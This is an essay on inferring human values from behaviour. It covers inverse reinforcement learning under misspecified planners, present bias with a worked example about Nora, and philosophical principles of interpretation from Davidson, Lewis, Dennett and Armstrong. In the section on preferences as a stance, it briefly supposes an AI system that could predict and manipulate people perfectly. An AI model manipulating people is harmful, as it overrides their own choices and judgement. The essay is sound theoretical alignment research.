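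In the notation used here, suppose that the observer's planner p_o never produces the same policy from two reward functions that are not equivalent. Let p_k be a different planner. Then the observer always infers a reward function equivalent to the true one, and never sees a policy that p_o could not produce, if and only if

p_k(R) = p_o(t(R)) for every reward function R,

where t replaces each reward function with an equivalent one.

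If the condition holds, the observer sees p_o(t(R)) and infers some reward function that p_o turns into this policy. That function must be equivalent to t(R), and so to R. Conversely, suppose the observer always infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. Then the condition holds if we define t(R) as the function it infers when the true reward function is R.

The other agent can therefore decide differently, provided it behaves as the observer would with a harmlessly altered version of the same values. Skalse and Abate also show that only three kinds of alteration, alone or combined, preserve the ranking of policies. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. The third adds a bonus for arriving in a state and takes it away on leaving, with an adjustment for how much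 the future counts.

If Dev's consistency β differs from Ann's, Dev behaves as Ann would if all her rewards were scaled up or down by the same factor. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about agents that choose with different amounts of randomness. Ann will therefore know which drink to bring Dev even if she is wrong about β. Cleo's β is negative, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking, so she will bring the wrong drink every time if Dev's β is positive.

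Whether a difference is harmless depends on what the observer wants to do. A mistake about β, for example, still matters when Ann has to decide who gets the last cup. So declaring two reward functions equivalent is partly a decision about which features of a person's values matter.

### Small errors with large effects

Planners rarely differ only in these convenient ways, so theorists have also asked whether a nearly correct model of the planner gives nearly correct values. Hong and colleagues first prove that it may not when actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed planner, any set of observed actions and any margin, however small, there is a possible true planner that stays within that margin of the assumed one in every situation and for every reward function. Each observed action is the most likely one for this true planner, yet the squared error in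 the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

The proof changes the planner's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. Any exact pressure on the pedal is one of infinitely many, so the planner can make that pressure far more likely without noticeably changing its overall behaviour. Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived, since real people would be almost as likely to press the pedal slightly harder.

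Hong and colleagues also give a condition under which small errors in the assumed planner cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Roughly, if increasing some reward makes an action less attractive, increasing it further must not make the action more attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never lead them to choose vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2D/c, where D measures how far the assumed planner's choices differ from the person's, averaged over the situations the person encounters, and c measures how sharply the probabilities of actions respond to the rewards. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the bound is 0.04, or a typical error of at most 0.2. But they also found a simple navigation task that violates the condition.

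They tested the idea with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players did not allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer that assumed near-perfect play therefore misjudged where they were trying to land. The estimate steadily improved as the researchers made the observer's assumptions about how people play more realistic. This result is encouraging, but the players' goal was a single number, the position of the pad, and nobody doubted that they wanted to land on it.

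Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude more pessimistically that very mild errors in the planner can lead to very large errors in the reward. They object to Hong and colleagues' use of the numerical distance between reward functions to measure error. Multiplying every reward by a thousand creates a huge distance but doesn't change what the agent should do, and if all the rewards are tiny, a reward function and its exact opposite are close together. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that adjusts for scale and is zero only if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

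Suppose that in the tea example Dev's β is now 1 and Dev values tea over coffee by only 0.02, so Dev would take tea 50.5% of the time. The menu lists coffee first, which lowers this to 49.5%. An observer that ignores the menu's order gets Dev's behaviour wrong by one percentage point and concludes that Dev prefers coffee. This error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure but as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's, because it exactly reverses Dev's ranking.

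If the observer is only going to bring Dev a drink, Hong and colleagues' measure seems more sensible, since Dev hardly cares. Skalse and Abate want a measure that is small only when it would be safe to optimise the inferred values in place of the real ones. That standard is right for a powerful machine that will pursue those values as far as it can. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how the observer will use what it infers.

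Mistakes about the situation can be as harmful as mistakes about the planner. According to Skalse and Abate, Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic. For example, an observer that does not know a café has run out of coffee will take an order for tea as evidence that the customer prefers tea.

More recent theorems mostly show how errors of a given size affect the inferred values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) covers errors in estimating what the other agent does. Its bound multiplies these errors by 1/(1 − γ), among other factors, where γ is the weight the agent gives the future at each step. When γ is 0.95, this factor is 20. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers errors in modelling what people believe about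 their surroundings. The resulting bias shrinks with the square root of the error, so halving the bias requires cutting the error to a quarter of its size.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows the other agent to depart from the assumed planner, as long as a reward function close to the true one would explain its behaviour. The inferred values are then about as good a guide as the agent's own behaviour. But this condition holds only if the agent's errors look like slightly different wants. Cleo's behaviour looks like the opposite want, so the guarantee would be of little use to someone who assumed she was an ordinary chooser. These theorems are useful to an observer that already has reason to think its assumed planner is nearly right, but they provide no way to check this.

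### Language models that expect people to be rational

Language models seem to make a mistake of this kind when they predict what people will choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024), Liu and colleagues compared several models' predictions with a large set of human choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to a classic theory of rational choice than to what people chose. In that theory, people take the gamble with the higher average payout. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, and newer ones may do better.

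Liu and colleagues also compared what models and people infer about someone from that person's decisions. These inferences were highly correlated, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. A language model could therefore interpret behaviour much as a person would and make the same mistakes. If a man turns down a gamble because he misjudges the odds, both may conclude that he dislikes risk.

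This finding does not show that the models project their own choices onto people. A model that always chose the higher average payout could have predicted the same of people by projection, but it could also have used a theory of rational choice learned from its training text. A better test would use a tendency that a model has and people lack, such as an unusually strong preference for the first option in a list. If the model also predicted that tendency in people, projection would be the more likely explanation.

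### How similar the agents have to be

Some differences between the observer and the other agent matter more than others, so no single degree of similarity is enough. When a difference would reverse the inferred values, projecting beats guessing only if the other agent is more likely than not to share the observer's way of deciding. In the poker hand, an observer that projects is right about what Alice wants exactly when she judges hands as it does. If she is equally likely to want money or Bob, a coin toss would be right half the time, so projecting is worse than guessing when the chance that she judges hands as the observer does is below 50%.

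A difference that affects only the strength of a preference leaves more room for error. Ann's preference for tea is 1 and her consistency is 2, and she keeps the last cup because she thinks Dev cares less. Dev takes tea 70% of the time, so Dev's preference is 0.85 divided by Dev's consistency. Ann is right to keep the cup as long as Dev's consistency is above 0.85, which is less than half of hers.

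Some researchers expect similar agents to respond to each other's experiences even without deliberately projecting. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, a speculative essay, suggests that an agent learning to predict its own rewards will partly apply the same predictions to others, because it represents its own pain and another's pain in similar ways. The more alike the two agents are, the stronger this effect should be. Training on human writing might lead an AI system to represent people more as it represents itself, but the essay notes that the system may also lack a human body, run in a data centre and be easy to copy.

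Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, reports that small neural networks developed shared representations of themselves and a partner in a simple cooperative game. This happened when the networks were the right size for the task, since a network that is too large can memorise each situation separately. According to the essay, larger models should extend empathy more widely, so the two sources differ on the effect of size. Whatever that effect is, an agent that represents itself and another agent in the same way will treat them alike even when they differ.

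### Whether an agent can detect the mismatch

An observer can notice that another agent decides differently if that agent does something the observer's own planner could not produce, as when a tired diner orders the second dish. Skalse and Abate's condition for safe projection excludes such behaviour, but a real observer could use it as a warning.

Poor predictions are an unreliable warning, because accuracy can stay almost the same while the inferred reward gets much worse. With the exact model of a perfect planner, Shah and colleagues' method predicted 25.7% of moves on new grids for agents that planned perfectly, and 24.2% for the same agents with randomness added. Yet the reward it recovered fell from 98.1% to 8.7%. Both prediction scores were low partly because several moves were equally good from some squares.

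The observer cannot get a warning from Hong and colleagues' bound either. To calculate D, it would have to compare its own planner with the other agent's at the true reward function, which it is trying to find.

EMOTE offers a partial check, because people can look at the altered scenes and see what the learner has treated as equivalent. If the Imagination Network has to change a scene a lot before the learner would act as the other agent did, the learner and the other agent may not be analogous. But a large change could equally mean that the other agent has unfamiliar wants and pursues them well. A small change doesn't guarantee that the two are analogous, since moving one dish up the menu is enough to make a tired diner's habit look like a preference.

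## Why similarity does not show which tendencies are values and which are errors

Suppose an observer knew that another agent makes decisions exactly as it does. The observer could then predict the other agent's choices by considering what it would do in the same situation. But to learn what the other agent values, it would still have to decide which of their shared tendencies are values and which are errors. Choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later show how much depends on that decision, because economists can measure how strongly people favor the earlier payment.

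### An example with two pairs of payments

Nora is indifferent between £10 today and £15 in a week. She is also indifferent between £10 in ten weeks and £10.50 in eleven. So she wants £5 extra to wait a week when she could have the money today, but only 50p extra when both payments are at least ten weeks away.

Economists often describe choices like these with two numbers. One, δ, reduces the value of a payment for each week of delay. The other, β, reduces the value of everything that is not immediate by the same factor, so that £10 in t weeks is worth 10βδᵗ now. As O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, explain, estimating both numbers requires some choices between the present and the future and others between two future dates. Nora has given one answer of each kind. If the value of money to her is proportional to the amount, then

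10βδ¹⁰ = 10.5βδ¹¹, so δ = 10 / 10.5, or about 0.95;

10 = 15βδ, so β = 10 / (15 × 0.952) = 0.70.

Economists call a β below 1 *present bias*. The figure of 0.70 depends on the assumption about money. If the value of money rose only with the square root of the amount, the same answers would give a β of 0.84. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that discounting applies to when people enjoy something, not to when they are paid. Someone who can borrow or save should take whichever payment adds more to her wealth. So suppose Nora has no savings, cannot borrow, and spends money on the day she gets it.

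Her 0.70 might still reflect a belief. If she thinks three in ten promised payments never arrive, however long the wait, any promised £10 should be worth £7 to her before ordinary discounting. Payments in ten and eleven weeks would be equally risky, so she would still ask for only 50p to wait the extra week. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention that experiments face this problem, along with the trouble of collecting a later payment. Some researchers have suggested delaying every payment to remove both problems, but this also removes any effect of present bias. An observer could instead guarantee the payments and see whether the 0.70 disappears. Suppose it does not.

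### Two observers with the same numbers

Finn and Grace both want to help Nora. All three have a δ of 0.95 and a β of 0.70, produced by the same mental process, so "others decide as I do" is true for both Finn and Grace. But Finn regards his β as a weakness that makes him neglect next week, while Grace thinks today really does matter more to her and sees no mistake. Nora has never thought about whether her own β is a mistake.

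Someone offers Nora £10 today or £13 in a week, and asks Finn and Grace each to choose for her. Grace counts the factor of 0.70 as part of what Nora values, so she values the £13 at 0.70 × 0.952 × £13, or £8.67, and chooses the £10. Finn counts the factor as an error and leaves it out, so he values the £13 at £12.38 and chooses that for Nora instead.

Grace puts the 0.70 in Nora's reward function and pairs it with a planner that picks the best option. Finn puts it in the planner, which shrinks every delayed reward before choosing. Both pairs of reward function and planner produce exactly what Nora does. Both observers have also projected correctly, since each attributes to Nora the planner they attribute to themselves.

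The 0.95 is also open to dispute. The economist Bryan Caplan, to whom Rizzo and Whitman respond in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, argues that future wellbeing should count exactly as much as present wellbeing, so any discounting is irrational. An observer who agreed with him would drop both numbers. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt figures like Nora's for a different reason. At 0.95 a week, she would care about a year from now only 8% as much as about today, even without the 0.70, and they think nobody discounts at such a rate year after year.

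| Offered next week instead of £10 today | Grace keeps both numbers | Finn drops the 0.70 | An observer who drops both |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10.20 | Takes £10 today | Takes £10 today | Waits |
| £13 | Takes £10 today | Waits | Waits |
| £16 | Waits | Waits | Waits |

Finn and Grace disagree whenever next week's payment is between £10.50 and £15. Measuring Nora's choices to the penny would not narrow this range.

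### Whose choice should count

Nora's own choices conflict. Ten weeks in advance, she would choose £13 in the eleventh week over £10 in the tenth, but when the tenth week came she would take the £10. This change of mind does not show which decision was the mistake, though it seems to favour Finn, since a person who plans to wait and then does not appears to have made an error. In advance she may see more clearly, or she may fail to appreciate what £10 will mean to her on the day. Deliberation does not settle the question either, although it seemed to give agents some authority over their own values, because Nora would reach one answer in advance and another when the £10 is available.

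O'Donoghue and Rabin side with the advance decision. They propose judging a person's welfare by her "long-run utility", which means setting β to 1. They acknowledge that economists have no agreed standard, and recommend stating one's assumption and checking whether the conclusion holds under others. Bayer, in *Overcompensating for Present Bias*, studies people who know that they are present-biased and try to correct for it. He adopts the opposite standard, treating their present-biased preferences as their true ones, and finds that someone with a β of 0.7 who corrects her bias completely makes herself worse off. His standard all but guarantees this result, because if her present-biased preferences define her welfare, no departure from them can raise it. *Procrastination Talk* (2014), a set of lecture slides, describes present bias as a bias "(only) relative to" the standard model of a fully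 rational person.

Some early work on present bias tried to avoid taking sides by approving a change only if the person would favour it at every date. This standard settles some comparisons but not others. Suppose Nora must choose between £10 immediately and £13 a week later, once today and again next week. By her present-biased reckoning today, taking the £10 both times is worth £16.67 and waiting both times is worth £16.92. She would give the same ranking if asked last month or next week, so Finn and Grace can agree on it without agreeing about the 0.70. But today Nora would most like to take the £10 now and wait next week, which is worth £18.25 to her, whereas last month she would have most liked to wait both times. The standard doesn't rank those two plans, and Finn and Grace disagree about them.

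Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose another way to avoid taking sides. They say that a person unambiguously chooses one option over another if she never picks the other when the first is available. Nora unambiguously chooses £16 next week over £10 today, because she would do so whether asked on the day or in advance. Her choice between £10 and £13 depends on when someone asks, so neither option counts as better for her. Applying this standard never overrules a choice or requires a judgement about the 0.70, but it gives no answer in exactly the cases where Finn and Grace disagree. It also defines welfare by choice. Bernheim (2008) defends this by arguing that the alternatives, recovering a person's true objectives from incoherent choices or measuring her wellbeing directly, face serious conceptual difficulties. Adopting the definition for that reason is still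 a decision about what matters.

Nora can also be wrong about herself in ways both Finn and Grace could recognise. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people *naive* if they do not foresee how their preferences will change, and *sophisticated* if they do. A naive person may predict hundreds of times that she will start a diet tomorrow. If Nora expects to wait for the £13 and then takes the £10, her prediction was false. She would become sophisticated if she corrected the prediction, but her β would still be 0.70.

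A sophisticated Nora might pay to lock her money away until the eleventh week, and Finn would take this as proof that she disowns the 0.70. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against drawing quick conclusions from apparent commitments. People who keep buying small packets of snacks may be protecting themselves from overeating at home, or they may wrongly expect, every time, that they will not want many. Benhabib and colleagues (2009), in *Present-bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and fixed costs*, note that most anomalies of this kind are consistent with standard rationality if people have preferences over sets of actions. For example, someone might prefer not to have sweets in the house because resisting them is unpleasant. They also mention models that explain the same anomalies as a contest between several selves in one person. Even if Nora locks her money away to control her later self, this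 shows only what she wants at the time, and in the tenth week she might pay to get the money out.

### Rules for interpreting other people

Philosophers of language have long asked how to interpret a speaker when her beliefs, her desires and the meanings of her words are all unknown. They usually answer with rules for the interpreter. The bridge assumption resembles one of these rules, the *principle of humanity*, which Grandy proposed in *Reference, meaning, and belief*. Under this principle, the interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires to other people so that the relations among those beliefs, those desires and the world are as similar as possible to the interpreter's own.

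Grandy offered this as an improvement on the *principle of charity*, which the philosopher Donald Davidson did most to develop. Davidson's interpreter looks for consistency in what a speaker thinks, and assumes that the speaker is responding to the same features of the world as the interpreter would in her position. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), a shopper picks up a tin of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that this is tuna. A crude principle of charity, which treats as many of his beliefs as possible as true, implies that he wants anchovies. The principle of humanity allows for a mistake if the tins look so alike that the interpreter would have made it too.

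Siantonas (2023), in a doctoral thesis on principles of charity, distinguishes principles that govern when an interpreter is justified from principles that govern what makes an interpretation true. If the principle of humanity only justifies interpreters, Finn could follow it perfectly and still be wrong about Nora, but if it determines what is true of her, the best interpretation would be the true one.

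The principle of humanity supports both observers' interpretations of Nora. Finn finds in himself a steady concern for the future that impulse distorts, and he attributes the same pattern to Nora. Grace finds in herself a special concern for today and attributes that to Nora. Nora resembles both of them, as the principle requires, but the principle does not specify which description of themselves they should start from.

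Davidson's principle has the same result for a different reason. His interpreter tries to find the other person "a lover of the good", as the interpreter understands the good. If Finn thinks it is bad to neglect next week, he has a reason to treat the 0.70 as a lapse from what Nora cares about, but if Grace thinks it is good to favour today, she has no such reason. *Charity Goes Deep* argues that for Davidson charity is not optional. But even a rule that every interpreter must follow can lead two interpreters to different answers if each has to apply it using their own opinions.

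The philosopher David Lewis gave the fullest list of rules and was open about where they come from. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He wants to know which constraints lead from the physical facts to the mental ones, and is not proposing a practical method. He lists six constraints, two of which directly concern desires. The *Rationalization Principle* requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, so that he takes the option that best serves his desires given his beliefs. Lewis's version of the principle of charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to. Lewis anticipates the complaint that this is only the interpreter's opinion, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

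He then improves on this crude form of charity. Karl and his interpreters should share some underlying system of basic values, but their desires differ because experience has given them different beliefs. They share these values only approximately, since training also changes people's basic values. Karl, for example, may or may not have learned to like raw eel.

Lewis's constraints rule out the sign-flipped account of Alice, because it violates both principles. They are less decisive about Nora. The Rationalization Principle supports Grace's account, because on it Nora takes the better option every time, and Lewis allows desires to vary over time. Charity supports whichever account the interpreter finds more sensible. Grace can satisfy both principles, but Finn has to compromise, either by attributing to Nora a desire he thinks she ought not to have or by describing her as less rational than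 she could be. Lewis accepts that in some cases, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief, no interpretation fits all the constraints perfectly and different compromises lead to different interpretations.

Robert Williams later built on Lewis in a proposal that Siantonas discusses. Williams holds that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes her actions most *substantively* rational given her experiences. This requires more than pursuing her aims consistently, whatever they are. Siantonas objects that no one has yet given a satisfactory account of this kind of rationality. Finn and Grace would need one, because they disagree about whether it is substantively rational to count next week at 0.70. Siantonas's own theory is that the correct interpretation is the one on which the person is best disposed to acquire knowledge. That theory concerns only beliefs, and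 Finn and Grace already agree about all of Nora's.

Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a rule for prediction. In a passage quoted by Armstrong, Dennett recommends treating something as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act on them. *Rationality in Linguistic Interpretation* describes this as treating the agent as perfectly rational, or nearly so. Successful prediction justifies the stance, as when someone predicts a game-playing program's moves by assuming that it wants to win. But Finn and Grace both predict that Nora will take the £10, Finn because he thinks she will give in to temptation and Grace because she thinks Nora prefers it, so a correct prediction would not support one explanation over the other.

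### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), arguing that an agent's having certain preferences is an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose and "is not a fact about the world". Armstrong was replying to a commenter who accepted that simplicity cannot separate a planner-reward pair from its sign-flipped counterpart, but thought it might still separate a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who pursues a bad outcome and reliably fails.

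Armstrong's *preference stance* differs from Dennett's intentional stance in its purpose. People adopt the intentional stance to predict an agent, and the preference stance to find out what the agent wants so that they can provide it. Armstrong argues that a good interpretation for one purpose may be a bad one for the other. The two purposes seem inseparable to people because they use the same evolved empathy for both. This empathy makes the usual interpretation of human behaviour easy for humans, but the interpretation is not simple. Similarly, "Thor is angry" seems like a simple explanation of thunder, although it is far more complicated than electromagnetism. An AI system without human empathy might predict and manipulate people perfectly and conclude that everyone is fully rational, and on Armstrong's view "it would not be wrong".

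If Armstrong is right, Finn and Grace agree on every fact about Nora and differ only in the stance they take towards her. But then it is unclear how anyone could misread another person. Armstrong raises this objection himself in *Dehumanisation errors*. He answers that people interpret behaviour in roughly the same way, and that an error is a departure from this shared practice. He accepts that some cases remain uncertain because people do not agree perfectly.

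This answer works for Alice, since hardly anyone would accept the sign-flipped account of her. It works less well for Nora, because people may well disagree about her. Oddly, it also implies that if most people agreed with Grace today and with Finn in fifty years, an observer who kept giving the same account of Nora would go from right to wrong, although nothing about her had changed. That might be acceptable for judgements of rudeness, which depend on what other people think, but it is harder to accept for judgements of what someone wants.

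Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour and simplicity do not determine preferences, but it does not by itself establish that preferences are not facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* draws a similar distinction in discussing W. V. O. Quine, who argued that nothing could settle whether a speaker's word "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. Quine meant that there is no answer, not just that the answer is hard to discover. This conclusion required the further premise that meaning is nothing beyond what a speaker's observable behaviour reveals. To conclude that preferences are not facts, Armstrong likewise needs the premise that no physical fact about a person amounts to her wanting something.

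Someone who holds that preferences are facts can deny this premise. According to the encyclopedia, Quine held that once we know the average speed of a gas's molecules, there is nothing more to know about how hot it is. A list of every molecule's speed need not mention temperature, but this does not make temperature a stance. Lewis treats desires in much the same way. The constraints he lists are platitudes that define what a desire is, so the physical facts about Karl and the meaning of "desire" together settle what Karl wants. Lewis adds that if anyone proved that two different interpretations perfectly satisfied all the known constraints, the proof would show only that some constraint was still missing.

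The dispute between Lewis and Armstrong is therefore partly about whether these constraints belong to the meaning of "desire" or are added assumptions. In ordinary cases the answer makes little difference to an observer, who needs the constraints either way. It matters more in Nora's case, but the comparison with temperature is also weaker there. The definition of temperature gives a reading for every gas, while the platitudes about desire give conflicting answers about the 0.70. To show that Finn and Grace disagree about a fact, Lewis's defenders would have to find the missing constraint and show that it is already part of what people mean by "desire", rather than choose it because it gives the answer they want.

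### Learning what "wanting" means from examples

Steve Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who compared motives to doorknobs, is less troubled by the lack of a definition. In the same exchange of comments under Armstrong's post *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, he imagines someone's first day at a factory. A colleague walks over to a machine, remarks that it is "flooping" again, and hits it. After enough of these incidents, the new worker knows roughly what flooping is. The machine usually makes a certain noise, often has a loose belt, and often has a gear out of place. Nobody has defined the word, and in some cases neither worker could say whether the machine is flooping, but both can use the word.

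Byrnes thinks that aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" from labelled examples in the same way, then "wants to braid their hair", and eventually "wants" in general. He sees no conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which on his reading shows that people do not fit the model of an agent pursuing a reward function. He adds that the more labelled examples the aliens have, the less their starting assumptions matter, and that with an astronomical number they could look up the answer. Another commenter in the thread also doubts that an interpreter has to resemble the people it interprets, because merchants have long dealt successfully with distant peoples who may have thought very differently.

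This is a serious challenge to the idea that an observer needs to reason from its own case. If wanting is an ordinary concept, a machine with nothing in common with people could learn it from examples they label, without assuming that others decide as it does. The labels would reflect human judgements, but so do the labels used to teach any ordinary concept, such as "doorknob".

The ordinary concept of motivation may be too broad to separate values from errors. One of Byrnes's examples is that a person in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do X. By that standard, Nora wants the £10 today, and ten weeks ago she wanted to wait for the £13. Both statements are true, but they don't determine which want an observer should serve. The aliens would have to learn a narrower concept, such as what someone wants on balance or would be glad to have, and Finn and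 Grace would label Nora differently.

Broken diets and failed attempts to give up smoking are common, so Byrnes could not easily dismiss Nora as an edge case, even though he expects some questions about people's motives to meet with the reply "what exactly do you mean?" To show that labelled examples are enough, he would need evidence that people from different backgrounds label new cases like Nora's alike, and that learners with different starting assumptions, trained only on clear cases, extend the concept to present bias in the same way. If the learners agreed only after someone added a thousand present-biased choices labelled as lapses, their agreement would come from those labels.

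### Values that explain one another

De Font-Reaulx also treats values as facts, and thinks they are more orderly than most researchers suppose. He takes a value to be a psychological fact about how someone would judge an outcome if she encountered it. People care about far more outcomes than they ever get the chance to act on. For instance, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health, which the cousin presumably values.

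De Font-Reaulx expresses this reasoning as a formula in which the value of an outcome is its basic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccine will cut her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and that having flu is 100 points worse for her than not having it. If she does not care about vaccination for its own sake, the vaccine is worth 6 points to her. An observer who knows how she feels about flu and what she believes about the vaccine can infer that she values being vaccinated. An observer who sees her get the vaccine can reason the other way and conclude that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx objects that a single reward function loses these connections because it records how much Miriam values the vaccine but not why.

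The connections could resolve part of the disagreement about Nora. If she wants £10 today because she needs bus fare to a job interview, her impatience follows from other things she values, and Finn would have no reason to call it an error. If she wrongly believes she will lose her home unless she pays someone £10 today, Grace would have no reason to call it a basic concern for the present. An observer who asks why Nora wants the money now might explain most of the 0.70 by her circumstances and beliefs.

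Some of Nora's tendency to favor the present may remain after every such explanation. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health and values health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason why he hates pain. Every chain of reasons ends with something the person wants for its own sake, so Nora's inability to say why today matters more does not show that she is making a mistake. A bare preference for the present and a bare distortion in how she weighs the future would both appear at the end of the chain, where she has no further reason to give.

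The formula does not exclude an account in which every value has the opposite sign either. If every basic value changes sign, so does every value that depends on it, and the connections between them stay the same. De Font-Reaulx rules out this account by assuming that people act to get what they want.

He also cites neuroscience studies that, he says, show that the brain computes expected values in a common currency. That evidence could support a stronger claim if researchers could identify the brain's measure of value without first assuming that people choose what they value. They would then have to find out whether the 0.70 is already in that measure or enters only when the brain turns values into actions. De Font-Reaulx leaves a related question open. If someone smokes only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, should a machine help him smoke, or give him what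 he would want if he knew the truth? Knowing every connection between the smoker's values would not answer that question.

### A real division in the mind

Perhaps values and errors belong to different parts of the mind, whether or not anyone has found those parts. One process in Nora's brain might produce the 0.95, and another, active only when a reward is within reach, might produce the 0.70. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention models in which two such processes compete and how strongly a person discounts depends on the situation. If brain research confirmed such a model, Finn's division of Nora's tendencies would at least match a real division in her brain.

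Even a finding that Nora has two distinct processes would not show that Finn had labelled them correctly. Grace could accept the finding and reply that the fast process expresses what Nora cares about, while the slow one repeats what her parents taught her about thrift. Huckleberry Finn's loyalty to Jim was an impulse of this kind, and most readers take it as a better guide to his values than his considered principles. A defender of a real split therefore has to show both that there are two processes and why one of them, rather than the other, expresses the person's values.

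Lewis later suggested a way to attach labels that does not depend on one individual's behaviour. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he imagines a mass-produced calculator with a hardware state that stores a particular number in a memory register. One calculator has a manufacturing defect, so the state does not have its usual effects. We would still say that this calculator has the number in its register, because the state stores that number in calculators of this model. Lewis proposes to interpret people in the same way. A man might desire fame, although nothing in his own behaviour suggests it, because he is in the state that generally plays the role of desiring fame in human beings.

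Cleo says that she prefers coffee but nearly always takes tea. If her brain is in the state that leads most people to choose coffee, Lewis could say that she does prefer coffee and that something interferes with her choice. Neither her choices nor Ann's could have shown this. But this account makes Cleo's preference depend partly on facts about other people, so she could not establish it from her own case and then project it onto them. Lewis also admits that it may be unclear which group a person belongs to, and that two schemes of interpretation may be equally good. In the second case, he thinks that what the person wants is indeterminate to that extent.

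Comparing Nora with other people helps less when they share the tendency in dispute. If everyone has a β of 0.70, Nora is not abnormal, and the state behind her 0.70 has the same effects in her as in everyone else. It makes people take £10 today instead of waiting for £13, but lets them plan to wait when both payments are far away. Whether a state with those effects is a desire, or an obstacle to one, depends on what desires normally do.

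A desire normally guides planning as well as action. Someone who likes the sea, for example, arranges holidays near it. If Nora arranged to have money on the days when she would want it most, her 0.70 would be functioning like a desire. If she only planned against it, by locking money away or avoiding shops, it would be functioning like an obstacle. Finn and Grace might both accept this test, and it could give them an answer that neither had chosen beforehand. But many people do some of each. They save for a pension through deductions they cannot touch, and also set a little money aside for evenings when they expect to want to spend it.

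## What would count as evidence that the self-derived prior is correct

Finn and Grace both predict Nora's choices correctly but disagree about which of her tendencies are errors. Showing that the self-derived prior is correct therefore requires evidence that the other person decides as the observer does, and that the observer has correctly sorted the tendencies they share into values and errors. A good fit to behaviour, the most common kind of evidence, bears only on the first claim.

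### How much a good fit proves

Suppose that a person could show any of ten patterns of behaviour, and that the observer's own planner can produce only three of them, whatever reward function it receives. A rival model, such as one that uses the greedy planner, can produce all ten. If each model treats the patterns it allows as equally likely, the self-derived model gives each of its three a probability of 1/3, and the rival gives each of its ten a probability of 1/10. When the person shows one of the three, the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the two models made that observation, is

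(1/3) / (1/10) = 10/3, or about 3.3.

An observer that started with equal confidence in both models should now be 77% confident in its own. Two more such successes, in unrelated situations, would raise the ratio to 37 and its confidence to 97%. The self-derived model gains support because it would have failed if the person had shown any of the other seven patterns, whereas the rival could not have failed.

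The self-derived model and its sign-flipped version allow the same three patterns with the same probabilities, so any observation that would count against one would count equally against the other. The likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however many observations are collected. The tests that bear on values all add an assumption about which behaviour reveals what someone values, and some of these assumptions are easier to accept than others.

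### Prediction in unfamiliar settings

An observer can infer someone's reward function in one setting, hold it fixed, and test how well it predicts her choices in another setting where rival models make different predictions. For the tired diner, a researcher could reprint the menu in a different order. If she orders whatever comes first, she will switch dishes, but if she likes her original dish when she is tired, she will order it again.

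Researchers often use a weaker test, *held-out prediction*, in which they fit a model to most of a person's choices and predict the rest. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses it to study the familiar problem that any two options differ in many ways, so a choice between them does not show which difference mattered. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably prefers small classes, but the choice also fits a preference for names earlier in the alphabet.

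Researchers narrowed the possibilities by having a language model write reasons for choosing each of many options, then condense those reasons into ten dimensions, which for films included emotional depth and humour. They then inferred each participant's preferences from 20 choices using only these dimensions. This improved prediction of held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with using ten random dimensions.

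The result is good evidence that sensible assumptions about people's reasons help an observer predict their choices. But the held-out choices came from the same set of dilemmas or films, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test whether the dimensions work in other domains. The assumptions came from a language model's account of why people choose, so the study does not test inference from an observer's own case. The dimensions also already exclude some influences, so a student who really did choose universities alphabetically would probably not fit any of them.

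Passing a test in a new setting would be stronger evidence of a shared planner, but would still not identify values. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the method that best predicted moves on new grids inferred rewards that contained no information about what the simulated agents wanted.

### Comparison with a prior drawn from other people

A test of a self-derived prior should also compare it with an equally flexible prior built from data about people in general. If the population prior predicts just as well, using the observer's own case has not improved the predictions.

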